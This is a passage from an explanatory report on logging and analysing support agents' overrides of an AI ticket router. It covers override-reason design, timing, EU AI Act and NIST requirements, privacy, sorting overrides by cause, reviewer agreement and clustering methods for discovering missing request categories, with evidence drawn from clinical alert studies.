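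Doctors chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overridden alerts. For another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. So about 81% of the overrides had no explanation, even though the field was compulsory. Doctors added free text to under 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

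Two reviewers assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate, although their sample heavily overrepresented rare kinds of alert. A support desk therefore shouldn't discard an override just because the recorded reason is useless.

Support agents may well give better reasons than these doctors did. In the inpatient wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered, and anyone who sees that many will be tempted to choose whichever response dismisses them fastest. The hypothetical support desk would ask for only 2,000 reasons a month across its whole staff.

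The kidney-disease alert fired only 1,243 times in a year, and its designers wrote a menu of override reasons specifically for it. Doctors overrode it 742 times and chose a reason more specific than "other" in 661 of those cases, most often "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Doctors gave specific reasons much more often than in Riyadh, but most of the options describe what the doctor will do next. "Will review chart" doesn't show whether the alert was wrong, but one of the 98 free-text comments, "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease), does. Doctors could also postpone the alert to the next visit without giving a reason. They did so 182 times, and Samal and colleagues suggest that they may have been avoiding the question.

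A menu of reasons has the same weakness as the router's list of categories: somebody has to write it in advance. If the menu offers "wrong category", "wrong team" and "poor reply", a support agent handling a refund for a closed account will pick "wrong category", and her override will look like thousands of ordinary corrections. Menus are still useful because the answers are easy to count. Free text can describe a problem that nobody anticipated, but many support agents will leave it blank, and the rest will use different words for the same thing.

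A "no category fits" button lets support agents record that none of the existing categories is right, which they can't do with the menu above or the label field. It works best as an extra choice in the list of categories, where agents would otherwise settle for the nearest label. The button doesn't record what the customer needed, so the software should follow it with a single optional line of text. Pressing it should take about as much effort as choosing a label. If it takes more, agents will go back to choosing the nearest label, and if it takes much less, some will use it to avoid looking for the right one.

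The button is more reliable when the list of categories is short. A support agent can know 20 categories well enough to be sure that none of them fits. Nobody could know Uber's thousands of contact types that well, so agents there would often press the button because they couldn't find the right one. A new employee may do the same even at a small desk. None of these studies tested such a button, so a desk should compare a sample of presses with the tickets before relying on the count.

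When a category does fit, a short menu of override reasons is probably enough: another category is right, the category is right but the reply is wrong, the customer has changed the request, or something else. The menu shouldn't include an item like "approved by support agent". If an agent skips the question, the log should show a blank, which is more useful than a reason chosen at random.

### When to ask

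A support agent can give her reason while the case is still open or after she has finished with the customer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb that tested both. In the pilot, 40 support agents used an LLM assistant that searched internal documents and drafted replies. They served customers in the United States over a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. The agents annotated more than 5,000 cases as they worked.

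Airbnb had support agents annotate each case in four ways and used the annotations to retrain its models. The agent said which of two draft replies was better and by how much. She also said whether she would use the draft and explained why in free text. She rated the relevance of the documents the draft was based on, and she flagged any knowledge the assistant had lacked, such as a policy or a practice that nobody had written down.

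Missing knowledge is the closest of the four to a missing category, because the support agent has to notice that something is absent. The two still differ, since an assistant can lack a document about a category that the router handles well.

At Airbnb, a human expert and an LLM also checked each annotation for conflicts with the reply that went to the customer. For example, a support agent might tell a customer the amount of a refund but fail to flag the amount as information the assistant had lacked. The invented desk could similarly look for cases where the support agent left "refund status" in place but asked the customer for new bank details. Airbnb didn't use the LLM to write the missing-knowledge annotations, because Zhao and colleagues thought writing them required too much practical understanding of the work.

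The timing test covered about 2,000 cases, with some support agents annotating during the conversation and others after it ended. For missing knowledge, annotating during the conversation raised agreement between the annotations and the replies from 63.9% to 76.5%. Timing made little difference to the other three steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend asking agents about missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait a little, and leaving the other steps until after the reply.

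The size of that gain depends on who rated the agreement. The published figures average the human and LLM ratings. Agreement rose from 70.3% to 76.8% in the human ratings and from 57.6% to 76.1% in the LLM ratings. The human figure is safer to plan around, and it is still a statistically significant improvement. An annotation can agree with the reply and still be wrong, because a support agent who misunderstood the problem could make the same mistake in both.

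A support desk should ask about an override when the support agent makes it. By then she has read the request and decided what to do, and the details are still fresh. The kidney-disease alert appeared earlier, when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and one doctor objected, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

The median times for Airbnb's four annotation steps add up to almost six minutes per case. Each support agent annotated about 11 cases a day, which would take roughly an hour. Surprisingly, Zhao and colleagues found these agents about as productive as those who didn't annotate, but the pilot was short, and the researchers warn that people may tire of the task. The missing-knowledge step had a median time of 1.6 minutes. At that rate, asking about all 40,000 decisions that support agents see at the invented desk would take nearly 1,100 hours a month, while asking about only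 the 2,000 overrides would take 54.

For larger teams, Zhao and colleagues suggest very short questions with "skip" as the default answer. That would reduce the burden, but judging by the Riyadh data, many people would probably skip. The desk would then hear mostly from staff who like giving feedback, and would need to correct for that before treating their answers as typical.

### What outside rules require

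The EU AI Act's rules on logs and overrides apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 12* requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It sets minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require them to record why they overrode it.

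The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Ordinary customer support appears to fall outside all of this. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, such as employment and essential services, and doesn't include sorting customers' requests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. Some support desks do work close to the listed uses, though, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of both high-risk and out-of-scope software. Software that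 only says which office or person should assess an application for public benefits is out of scope, as is software that handles complaints about loan decisions without assessing anyone's creditworthiness. Software that classifies emergency calls and routes responders is high-risk. Having a person check the output isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, so letting agents override the router doesn't by itself exempt it.

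A router could also become high-risk because of how it affects the company's own staff. The draft guidelines' high-risk category includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour and AI that monitors or evaluates their performance. The invented desk's router would probably qualify if it sent the best tickets to the support agents with the fastest response times. An AI tool that ranked staff by how often they overrode the router would probably qualify too.

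The guidelines give the contrasting example of a delivery platform that suggests busy areas to its couriers. The platform is out of scope partly because it doesn't penalize couriers for ignoring a suggestion and keeps "no specific registry" of who did. An override log that names agents is that kind of registry. Keeping one doesn't by itself make the router high-risk, but a desk that wants to stay clearly outside the rules shouldn't let any AI system use the log to assess its staff.

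There is still time to prepare, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses in areas such as employment until 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, so the examples may change before then.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which recommends a plan for monitoring AI after deployment. The plan should include mechanisms for "appeal and override" and for capturing and evaluating input from users (MANAGE 4.1, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). This is a reason to keep an override log, but the recommendation doesn't specify what to record. NIST is revising the framework, according to its *Manage* page. In a report on monitoring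 deployed AI, NIST (2026) also describes best practices and validated methods in this field as "nascent", so a support desk can't yet take its log fields from an established standard.

### Privacy and retention

The record combines customers' messages with information about employees, so the desk should store only what the analysis needs. It can mask names and account numbers in the closed-account message without losing anything useful, as long as it keeps the words about the closed account. It also has to check free text for these details, because support agents will sometimes paste them in.

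The log can identify each support agent by a code instead of a name. The analyst needs to know whether 30 similar overrides came from 20 people or from one person with an unusual habit, not who they are. Staff who expect managers to judge them by their override rate may accept labels they think are wrong, so the log would miss the cases it is meant to collect.

How long the desk should keep the text of requests depends partly on how rare a category it hopes to find. The 120 overridden closed-account refunds would be obvious within a month, but a category with five overrides a month would take six months to reach 30. The desk could keep the text of every request for a fixed period, such as six months, then delete it and keep the categories, scores and counts, along with a few anonymised examples of each problem it has identified.

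## Sorting overrides by cause

A complete record shows what a support agent did, but someone still has to work out why. Each of the invented desk's 2,000 overrides shows only that an agent disagreed with the router. In some of them the router was right and the agent was wrong, and in others either choice would have served the customer.

### How often the person is right

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic where an AI system proposed a diagnosis and treatment and a doctor made the final decision. The AI's and doctor's recommendations differed in 199 visits. Expert physicians rated both recommendations in all of those visits and in a sample of the rest. After weighting to represent all 461 visits, the AI's recommendation was rated better in 20.8% and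 the doctor's in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. Even if every visit where the doctor was rated better was among the 199, the doctor had the better answer in only about a quarter of the disagreements.

The comparison may overstate the AI's performance. K Health, which developed the AI, funded the study, and its employees took part in the review. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI. Doctors had to scroll down to see those recommendations, so some disagreements may not have been overrides, because the doctor never read the AI's advice. Doctors did better than the AI at adapting when information changed during the visit. A support agent has the same advantage when a customer adds a detail after the router has made its choice.

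Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of decision, as drug-safety alerts show. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that prescribers had overridden. Across the studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 83% to 100% for allergy alerts, from 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts, and from 12% to 87.5% for alerts about patients' kidney function. The inappropriate overrides also seem to have been riskier for patients. In one intensive care study, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

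Dismissing a warning is different from choosing a category, so these percentages don't apply to support desks. But their wide variation is a reason to calculate the share of justified overrides separately for each of the router's categories. If reviewers uphold nearly all the overrides of "refund status" and few of the overrides of "cancel order", the overall average won't be accurate for either category.

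In *A behavioral perspective on service center routing*, Schecter, Wowak and colleagues (2021) studied a setting much closer to a support desk. They analysed 79,994 calls to a North American technology company whose service centre had more than 180 staff and a protocol for passing calls between them. Staff often routed calls the way they always had, partly because of ties to particular colleagues, according to Roddel's *Humans vs. automation*, a University of Notre Dame article about the study. Departing from the protocol generally took more time and money, but it improved efficiency and effectiveness when the issue was especially difficult or the person routing the call was an expert.

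Roddel doesn't give the size of either effect, and the protocol assigned calls to colleagues rather than to categories. Still, a router trained on every departure from the protocol at that service centre would have learned a good deal from staff habits. Difficult calls might be a better place to look for missing categories, since a request that fits no category is likely to be hard to route, but the study didn't test that.

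### Five causes and their remedies

People also move work for reasons other than a mistake. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) found five main reasons why people reassigned software bug reports: to find the root cause, to determine who owned the problem, to balance workloads, because the report was poor, and because the proper fix was hard to determine.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose sorting doctors' and nurses' overrides of clinical AI by cause, because each cause calls for a different remedy. Their main example is an AI system that recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for some patients with heart failure. A clinician might override the recommendation for any of five reasons:

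- Private information. The patient has told the clinician that she isn't taking her medicines, and the chart doesn't mention it. The remedy is to give the AI that kind of information.
- Judgment. The clinician has the same facts as the AI and disagrees, as when an experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. Developers should use this override to retrain the AI.
- Workflow. The clinician agrees with the recommendation but has no time to counsel the patient during the visit. Developers should leave the override out of the training data.
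- Protocol. The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off on the treatment. The AI needs to take that rule into account.
- Capability. A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and makes a referral to cardiology to avoid the risk. The recommendation can stay as it is, but the nurse practitioner needs help, such as a checklist and a dosing schedule.

Clinicians don't usually say which of these causes applies. Singh and colleagues propose inferring the cause from the alternative the clinician chose, their past overrides, how their colleagues handle the same recommendation, and any reason they gave. They advise assigning a probability to each cause, because many overrides don't clearly belong to just one.

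### How training can suppress a sound recommendation

In a hypothetical case from Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a sound drug recommendation because they aren't confident about starting the treatment. The 15 who accept it know how to carry it out. A training method that gives every decision equal weight will still learn that referring the patient is better.

The method assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more valuable it is compared with the alternative. If $V_a$ is the value the model assigns to the clinician's alternative and $V_r$ is the value of the recommendation, the probability of an override is

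$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_a - V_r)}}$$

Training adjusts the two values until this probability matches what clinicians did. With 70% of them overriding, the best match is $V_a - V_r = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The model therefore ranks the referral above the drug and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

The mistake is hard to undo because clinicians can't accept or override a recommendation they no longer see. The override rate may even fall, which looks like an improvement.

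The same thing could happen at a support desk. Suppose a router correctly sends requests for corrected invoices to general support, but 35 of the 50 agents there have never issued a corrected invoice and pass the requests to finance. If the desk retrains the router on those transfers, the router will send all these requests straight to finance. General support will then get no practice at the task, and the log will contain no new evidence that the original routing was right.

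Incentives can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues note that a clinic paid for each visit earns more when a doctor refers a patient elsewhere in the organisation. Support agents judged by the number of tickets they close have a reason to transfer the slow ones.

To prevent suppression bias, Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant area. Each decision gets a weight of

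$$w = b_0 + b_1 k$$

where $k$ is the clinician's estimated capability, from 0 to 1, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are positive constants. In the example, the 15 acceptances outweigh the 35 overrides only if each counts for more than 35/15, or about 2.3 times, as much. If the 15 have a capability of 0.9 and the 35 have a capability of 0.2, $b_1$ must be more than about three times $b_0$. With a smaller ratio, the model would still learn the wrong answer.

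Singh and colleagues have not yet reported validation of this framework. They all work at Altitude, and the ideas came from work on a single clinical platform. They warn that the causes may overlap in practice and that the framework may not work in other settings. It is useful to a support desk mainly as a list of explanations to rule out before retraining the router.

### Adding the missing category

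Singh and colleagues' scheme has no category for correct decisions that the software cannot represent. A clinician who rejects the drug can order something else, but a support agent handling a closed-account refund has no correct label to choose.

Assigning this case to one of the five clinical causes would lead the desk to the wrong remedy. If the desk treats the override as a difference of judgment and retrains the router on the agent's replacement label, the router will learn to file closed-account refunds under "payment problem". If the desk attributes the override to private information, it will add data the router didn't need, since the customer had already mentioned the closed account in the first message. A missing category needs its own cause, "no category fits", and the remedy is to collect similar cases and consider a new label.

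The other causes carry over to support with small changes. Judgment becomes "wrong known category", where the router had the facts it needed but should have chosen another label on its list. Private information becomes "missing information". Workflow and protocol can share the heading "preference or workflow", as long as reviewers mark the overrides that follow a company rule, because the desk can add that rule to the router. Capability joins misreadings and wrong clicks under "support agent error", though that name is a little harsh for an agent who passes on a task nobody taught her, and the remedy in that case is training.

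### Questions to ask, in order

A reviewer can sort most overrides with four questions:

1. Given how the case ended, would any category on the list have led to the handling the customer needed? If not, the cause is "no category fits".
2. If a category does fit, was the router's choice acceptable? If it was, skip to question 4.
3. Did the router have the facts it needed when it made the decision? If so, the cause is "wrong known category". If not, it is "missing information".
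4. Was the support agent's choice also acceptable, or did she have a reason unrelated to the customer's problem, such as a full queue or a company rule? If so, the cause is "preference or workflow". Otherwise, it is "support agent error".

The order of the questions matters most for requests that lack both a category and a key fact. Suppose a customer writes only "Where is my refund?", and the payments page shows that the bank returned the money because the account is closed. A reviewer who starts with question 3 will file this under "missing information". The desk might then connect the router to the payments data, but the router would still have no suitable label. A reviewer who starts with question 1 will group the case with the other closed-account refunds.

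Sometimes the router and the support agent are both wrong and a third label is right. The cause is still "wrong known category" or "missing information", but the desk should train the router on the reviewer's label instead of the agent's.

The reviewer should be someone other than the support agent who made the override, and she shouldn't know which choice was the AI's. Otherwise she may defer to a colleague or to the software. Her form could show the request, a summary of how the case ended and the full list of categories, with the router's choice and the agent's in random order. She marks one, both or neither as acceptable, and can also say that no category fits. The summary has to leave out names and transfers, because "moved to the payments team" would reveal which choice was the agent's.

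The router can't choose "no category fits", so a reviewer who saw it as one of the two proposals would know that a person had made it. When someone pressed that button, the form can instead show the router's runner-up as the other proposal, with "no category fits" available as an answer on every case. The form can also show the runner-up when a support agent rewrote the reply or took over the conversation without changing the label.

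After the reviewer has judged the categories, an analyst can reveal who chose what and read the agent's stated reason. The clues that Singh and colleagues suggest are most useful at question 4. If one support agent sends every invoice correction to finance while her colleagues handle theirs themselves, she probably needs training. But a majority isn't always right, as the 35 clinicians show, so the analyst should compare her with people who have learned the task.

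### The invented desk's 500 overrides

The expert at the invented desk draws 500 of the month's 2,000 overrides at random and sorts them with these questions.

| Cause (invented results) | Overrides | Router's category acceptable? | What the desk should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong known category | 180 | No | Add corrected examples or clarify the label's description |
| No category fits | 100 | No | Group similar cases and consider a new label |
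| Missing information | 90 | No | Give the router the data or have the assistant ask for it |
| Preference or workflow | 70 | Yes | Add any company rule to the router and leave the rest out of training |
| Support agent error | 60 | Yes | Train staff and leave these out of the router's training |

The router chose the wrong category in 370 of the 500 cases, or 74%. Counting every override as a router error would include the other 130, in which the router's choice was acceptable.

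Only the 180 overrides under "wrong known category" are ready for ordinary retraining. The 90 with missing information now have correct labels, but the text the router received doesn't support them, so training on these examples would teach the router to assign categories without evidence. If the desk retrained the router on all 500 overrides as the support agents left them, almost two-thirds of the examples would be unsuitable.

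The expert found 100 overrides in her sample that fit no category, so the whole log probably contains about 400. The 95% confidence interval is about 340 to 460, assuming she sorted every case correctly. On average, about 30 of the 100 will be closed-account refunds. The other 70 could include further missing categories or one-off problems.

### Checking that reviewers agree

Another person might sort the same cases differently. To find out, the desk can have a second reviewer sort 100 of the 500 without seeing the first reviewer's answers. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because two people who often use the same heading will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

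$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each heading. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 cases and both use the five headings in the proportions in the table. Chance agreement is then 0.236, so kappa is 0.74. An overall kappa this high can still hide weak agreement on "no category fits", the heading that matters most for finding missing categories. Suppose each reviewer puts 20 cases under that heading, but only 12 cases appear in both sets. They agree on whether any category fits in 84 of the 100 cases, but they would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa for that question is only 0.5. The desk should therefore calculate kappa for "no category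 fits" separately.

The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed report kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Reviewers in those studies worked from written criteria for each type of alert, which the research teams had revised until everyone agreed. A support desk can likewise write down what each category covers, with examples of similar-looking requests that don't belong.

Zeltzer and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.756, but they calculated it from the reviewers' final scores, after reviewers who strongly disagreed had discussed the case with a third. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor had differed, the original two reviewers were at least two levels apart on a four-level scale, which led to this discussion. Cases in which a person and an AI disagree may be hard for reviewers too, so the desk should calculate kappa before any discussion.

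When two reviewers disagree about the same kind of request, the cause is often the category's description. If one thinks "refund status" covers refunds to closed accounts and the other doesn't, the desk should decide what the label means and how staff should handle those refunds before both reviewers sort the cases again.

### Experienced staff and newcomers

Giving more weight to experienced agents is reasonable when the choice is between two known categories. At the service centre that Schecter and colleagues studied, experts did better than others when they departed from the protocol, and someone who has handled hundreds of cancellations is likely to know which requests belong in that category. Weighting by experience also gives some protection against suppression bias.

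The effect of experience is less clear when the software is wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* used the Allegheny County glitch to compare child welfare hotline workers. In cases without a mandatory flag, after adjustment for case details, investigation rates were higher when the score was understated, by 13.8 percentage points for senior workers, 14.8 for regular staff who had started after the tool arrived and 14.0 for temporary staff. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were good, but its results don't support the idea that only veterans notice when a score is wrong.

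Singh and colleagues also warn that experienced people may share a bias, and that giving their judgments extra weight would amplify it. At a support desk, that bias could be a workaround. An agent with five years' experience may know to file closed-account refunds under "payment problem" and send the payments team a private message, and may no longer find this odd. A newcomer who doesn't know the workaround is more likely to press "no category fits", though sometimes only because she has overlooked a label.

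Singh and colleagues' method of estimating capability would make a missing category even harder to find. It estimates capability separately for each area of medicine, partly from how well the current model predicts the person's decisions in that area. A missing category has no area, so the desk has no record of who handles it well. A support agent who keeps overriding the router on closed-account refunds would also become harder to predict, so the method could give her decisions less weight even though she had found a missing category. Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. A support desk could check against final resolutions, but only if it recorded them in enough detail to distinguish a reissued refund from an ordinary one.

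The desk can avoid most of this problem by using experience weights only for overrides between known categories. For "no category fits", it should count every support agent equally and rely on the blind review to remove mistakes, since a reviewer can check whether a label fits without knowing who made the override. Suppose newcomers reported 21 of the 30 closed-account refunds in the sample. If each newcomer's override counted for a third as much as an experienced colleague's, the 30 reports would count as only 16, and the desk might overlook them for a less common problem that experienced agents reported more often.

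## From similar overrides to a new category

The expert at the invented desk has 100 overrides marked "no category fits" and now has to work out which belong together. She can sort that many by hand in an afternoon. Software becomes worthwhile for thousands of cases, or when the desk wants to search a whole month's requests for more of the same kind. The usual procedure is to convert each case into a vector, group similar vectors into clusters, have an LLM propose names, let staff merge and split the clusters, and then search for similar requests that nobody overrode.

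Suppose the 100 cases contain 15 types of request. Parcel-locker codes that don't work account for 34 cases, closed-account refunds for 30, and compensation requests that need a manager's approval for 20. Another four types occur twice each, and the other eight occur once each.

### Turning cases into clusters

A vector is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model called a text encoder computes from a piece of text. The encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

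$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

The customer's message alone can be a poor basis for comparison. Hong, Ng and colleagues (2024) show in *Dial-In LLM* that cosine similarity can fail to match the same intention in different words and fail to separate different intentions in similar words. For example, the closed-account message might have a similarity of 0.85 to "My refund went out on the 3rd and still isn't here", an ordinary refund-status request, but only 0.55 to "You've paid my money into a bank I left in March", another closed-account refund.

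The support agent's reason and the final resolution can correct this. Both closed-account cases ended with new bank details and a reissued refund. Vectors for those fields might therefore have a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary request. If the desk averages the two similarities, the other closed-account refund scores 0.73 and the ordinary request 0.55. The desk should first remove team names and standard phrases from these fields, or the software may group cases by who handled them.

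The most common clustering method, k-means, starts with a number of centres that somebody has to choose in advance. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Every case ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else. Another method, DBSCAN, groups vectors where a minimum number lie close together and leaves isolated ones out. That suits an override log better, because some problems occur only once. With a minimum of four, DBSCAN could find at most three of the 15 types at the invented desk, and a person would still have to read the other 16 cases.

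### How well software discovers new intents

Researchers call this task new intent discovery. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *LANID*, use an LLM to train a better encoder. Their method selects pairs of messages, some of them close neighbours and others made up of an outlying message and a nearby one from a dense area. The LLM answers yes or no to whether the two messages in a pair belong together. For each yes, the method adds a third message at random and trains the encoder to reduce

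$$\max\big(d(x,p)-d(x,n)+m,\;0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors, $x$ and $p$ are the matching pair, $n$ is the random message and $m$ is a margin. The value reaches zero once the random message is further from $x$ than the match is, by at least $m$. The method selects new pairs as the encoder improves, and finally runs k-means.

Fan and colleagues assume that the random message usually has a different intent, which is reasonable if no intent dominates the data. At the invented desk, 29 of the other 99 cases have the same type as any given closed-account refund. Nearly three in ten of the random messages would therefore match the refund, and training would still push it away from them.

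*NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025) uses the LLM during the clustering itself. After an initial round of k-means, the LLM summarises each cluster from about ten examples, and the encoder turns each summary into a second centre for its cluster. The method then reassigns messages using both centres. It also has the LLM rewrite the messages whose assignment is least certain to make them clearer. In one example, "Confusion regarding laziness" becomes a question about laziness in functional programming languages such as Haskell. The method keeps a rewrite only if it fits the clusters better than the original.

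This rewriting step could hide a missing category. The LLM is instructed to turn the message into a "perfect, unambiguous example of the chosen theme". If the nearest theme is refund status, a rewrite of the closed-account message that follows this instruction might leave out the closed account, making the message fit the wrong cluster better. A support desk should keep the original text for its reviewers.

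Both methods improved on earlier ones. The table gives clustering accuracy, which is the share of messages in the right group after the best possible matching of clusters to true intents. The methods had no labelled examples from the dataset in these tests.

| Clustering accuracy | Online banking, 77 intents | Technical questions, 20 intents | COVID-19 services, 16 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in the LANID tests | 66.9% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
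| LANID | 70.6% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| Best earlier method in the NILC tests | 55.1% | 69.2% | 57.4% |
| NILC | 59.5% | 76.6% | 68.8% |

These results don't show that LANID is better than NILC, because the two start from different encoders. On the COVID-19 data, the earlier methods that supplied those encoders differ by more than 22 points, which is more than either new method gains. In a separate test with some labelled examples, Wang and colleagues report 87.3% for NILC and 77.4% for LANID on the technical questions. But Fan and colleagues report between 81.8% and 87.5% for LANID on that dataset, depending on how many intents had labels, so NILC's advantage may be much smaller than it looks.

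The benchmark datasets also leave out much of what makes an override log difficult. The NILC tests gave the software the correct number of intents, which a support desk doesn't know. Wang and colleagues describe the test data for the version with some labels as balanced. A method that works only on common intents would do badly on that data, but so might a method suited to a log in which three types make up 84% of the cases. The messages come without account data, override reasons or resolutions.

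Hong and colleagues worked with more realistic data. They took 55,085 distinct sentences from more than 100,000 Chinese customer service calls in banking, telecommunications and insurance, and people grouped the sentences into 1,507 intents. The largest of the four English benchmarks they used for comparison has 150. Their method also doesn't need to know the number of intents. It tries several numbers of clusters, and an LLM trained on human judgments reads 20 sentences from each cluster and marks it good or bad. The method then chooses the number of clusters with the highest value of

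$$\frac{\text{good clusters}}{\text{bad clusters}+1}$$

To choose the number of clusters, the method divides the number of good clusters by the number of bad ones plus one, and picks the option with the highest score. If 40 clusters include 36 good ones and 60 include 57, the scores are 36/5, or 7.2, and 57/4, or 14.25, so the method uses 60. It keeps the good clusters and repeats the process on the remaining sentences. Late rounds can produce several small clusters with the same intent, so the last step merges clusters whose LLM-written names have similar meanings.

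K-means scored 0.79 and the full method 0.88 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with the human grouping. Hong and colleagues also trained a classifier on each method's clusters, and accuracy was 65% with k-means and 77% with the full method. The gain is substantial, but a router that got 23% of its requests wrong would still need a lot of supervision. The method was best on only one of the four English benchmarks.

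When five experts in Hong and colleagues' tests marked 100 clusters good or bad, their agreement beyond chance was 0.82 on a version of kappa for several reviewers. On a four-point scale, it fell to 0.59. Support agents should therefore give more consistent answers when asked whether a group of cases belongs together than when asked to rate it, even at a desk that sorts cases by hand.

### Naming, merging and splitting

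A plausible name can make a mixed cluster look coherent. *Taxi*, a system for organising the recorded steps of AI software, has its user decide which cases belong in a cluster before naming it. *Taxi* (2026) recommends reading cases from the edge of each cluster as well as the centre, because unrelated cases tend to appear at the edge. If the closed-account cluster also contains a few refunds to expired cards, someone who reads only the central cases might miss them.

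*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) gives an example of a useful split. A billing cluster contained refund delays, invoice errors, failed renewals and discount codes that didn't work. An LLM divided it into three clusters, one for refunds and invoice errors, one for renewal failures and one for discount problems. In another example, the LLM merged "Refund Not Received" with "Delayed Refund Processing", since both describe a customer waiting for money.

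That merge would be a mistake at the invented desk if the first cluster contained refunds to closed accounts. Those customers are also waiting for money, but waiting longer won't help them. Staff should merge clusters only if the cases needed the same handling, which they can easily check in the resolution field.

Once it is settled which tickets belong in the cluster, an LLM can propose a name. Hong and colleagues use names made of an action followed by its object, such as "inquire-insurance", and four experts judged about 94% of the best models' names correct. For the closed-account refunds, "reissue refund to new account" is more useful than "refund issue" because it describes the work to be done. The LLM should also see the names of neighbouring clusters, or it may propose a name that would also fit another cluster.

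The category also needs a written definition. Löwe and Silcock's system found the missing PIN category in their banking data and defined it as covering customers who have a working PIN and want a different one. The definition also included changing the PIN at a cash machine or while abroad, because the search had found those variants. The invented desk's definition could read: "The company has sent a refund to a bank account that the customer has closed. This includes customers who ask only where the money is, if the payment record shows that the bank returned it."

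Staff can also contribute categories that the software didn't find. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, describes merging machine-generated categories with a list from product managers. The machine-generated categories came from another chatbot's conversations, and the managers' list kept the result relevant to Microsoft's product. Support agents could provide a similar list, though they may propose categories for the cases they find most annoying.

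### Which overrides to read first

Medical alerts provide the best evidence that override comments can lead people to faults in software. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. The alerts followed written rules, such as recommending a beta blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more free-text override comments, 36,369 in total.

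One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 altogether, and compared them with the patients' records and the rules' logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings. They called a rule broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's logic, and improvable if it worked as written but had at least once failed to account for important information in a patient's chart.

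The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as neither. The comments exposed malfunctions in 75 rules, which is 62.5% of those reviewed and 26.6% of all 282. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But one confirmed failure was enough to count a rule as broken, so most of a broken rule's alerts may have been correct.

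The beta blocker rule failed because the software listed carvedilol, a beta blocker, under a different class. Doctors whose patients were already taking it left comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Another rule warned of low or missing potassium results, but it also fired if the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After a correction, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

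The closest parallel to a missing category was an improvable rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine. As the override comment "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" shows, the rule didn't distinguish eye drops from other forms of the drug, although patients using the drops don't need the test.

Aaron and colleagues then tested three ways to rank the 120 rules so that the faulty ones came first. A random order would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

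| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert shown | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The frequency ranking was close to chance over the whole list and worse than chance at the top. It used the number of comments per alert, so the result doesn't show how a ranking by the raw number of comments would perform.

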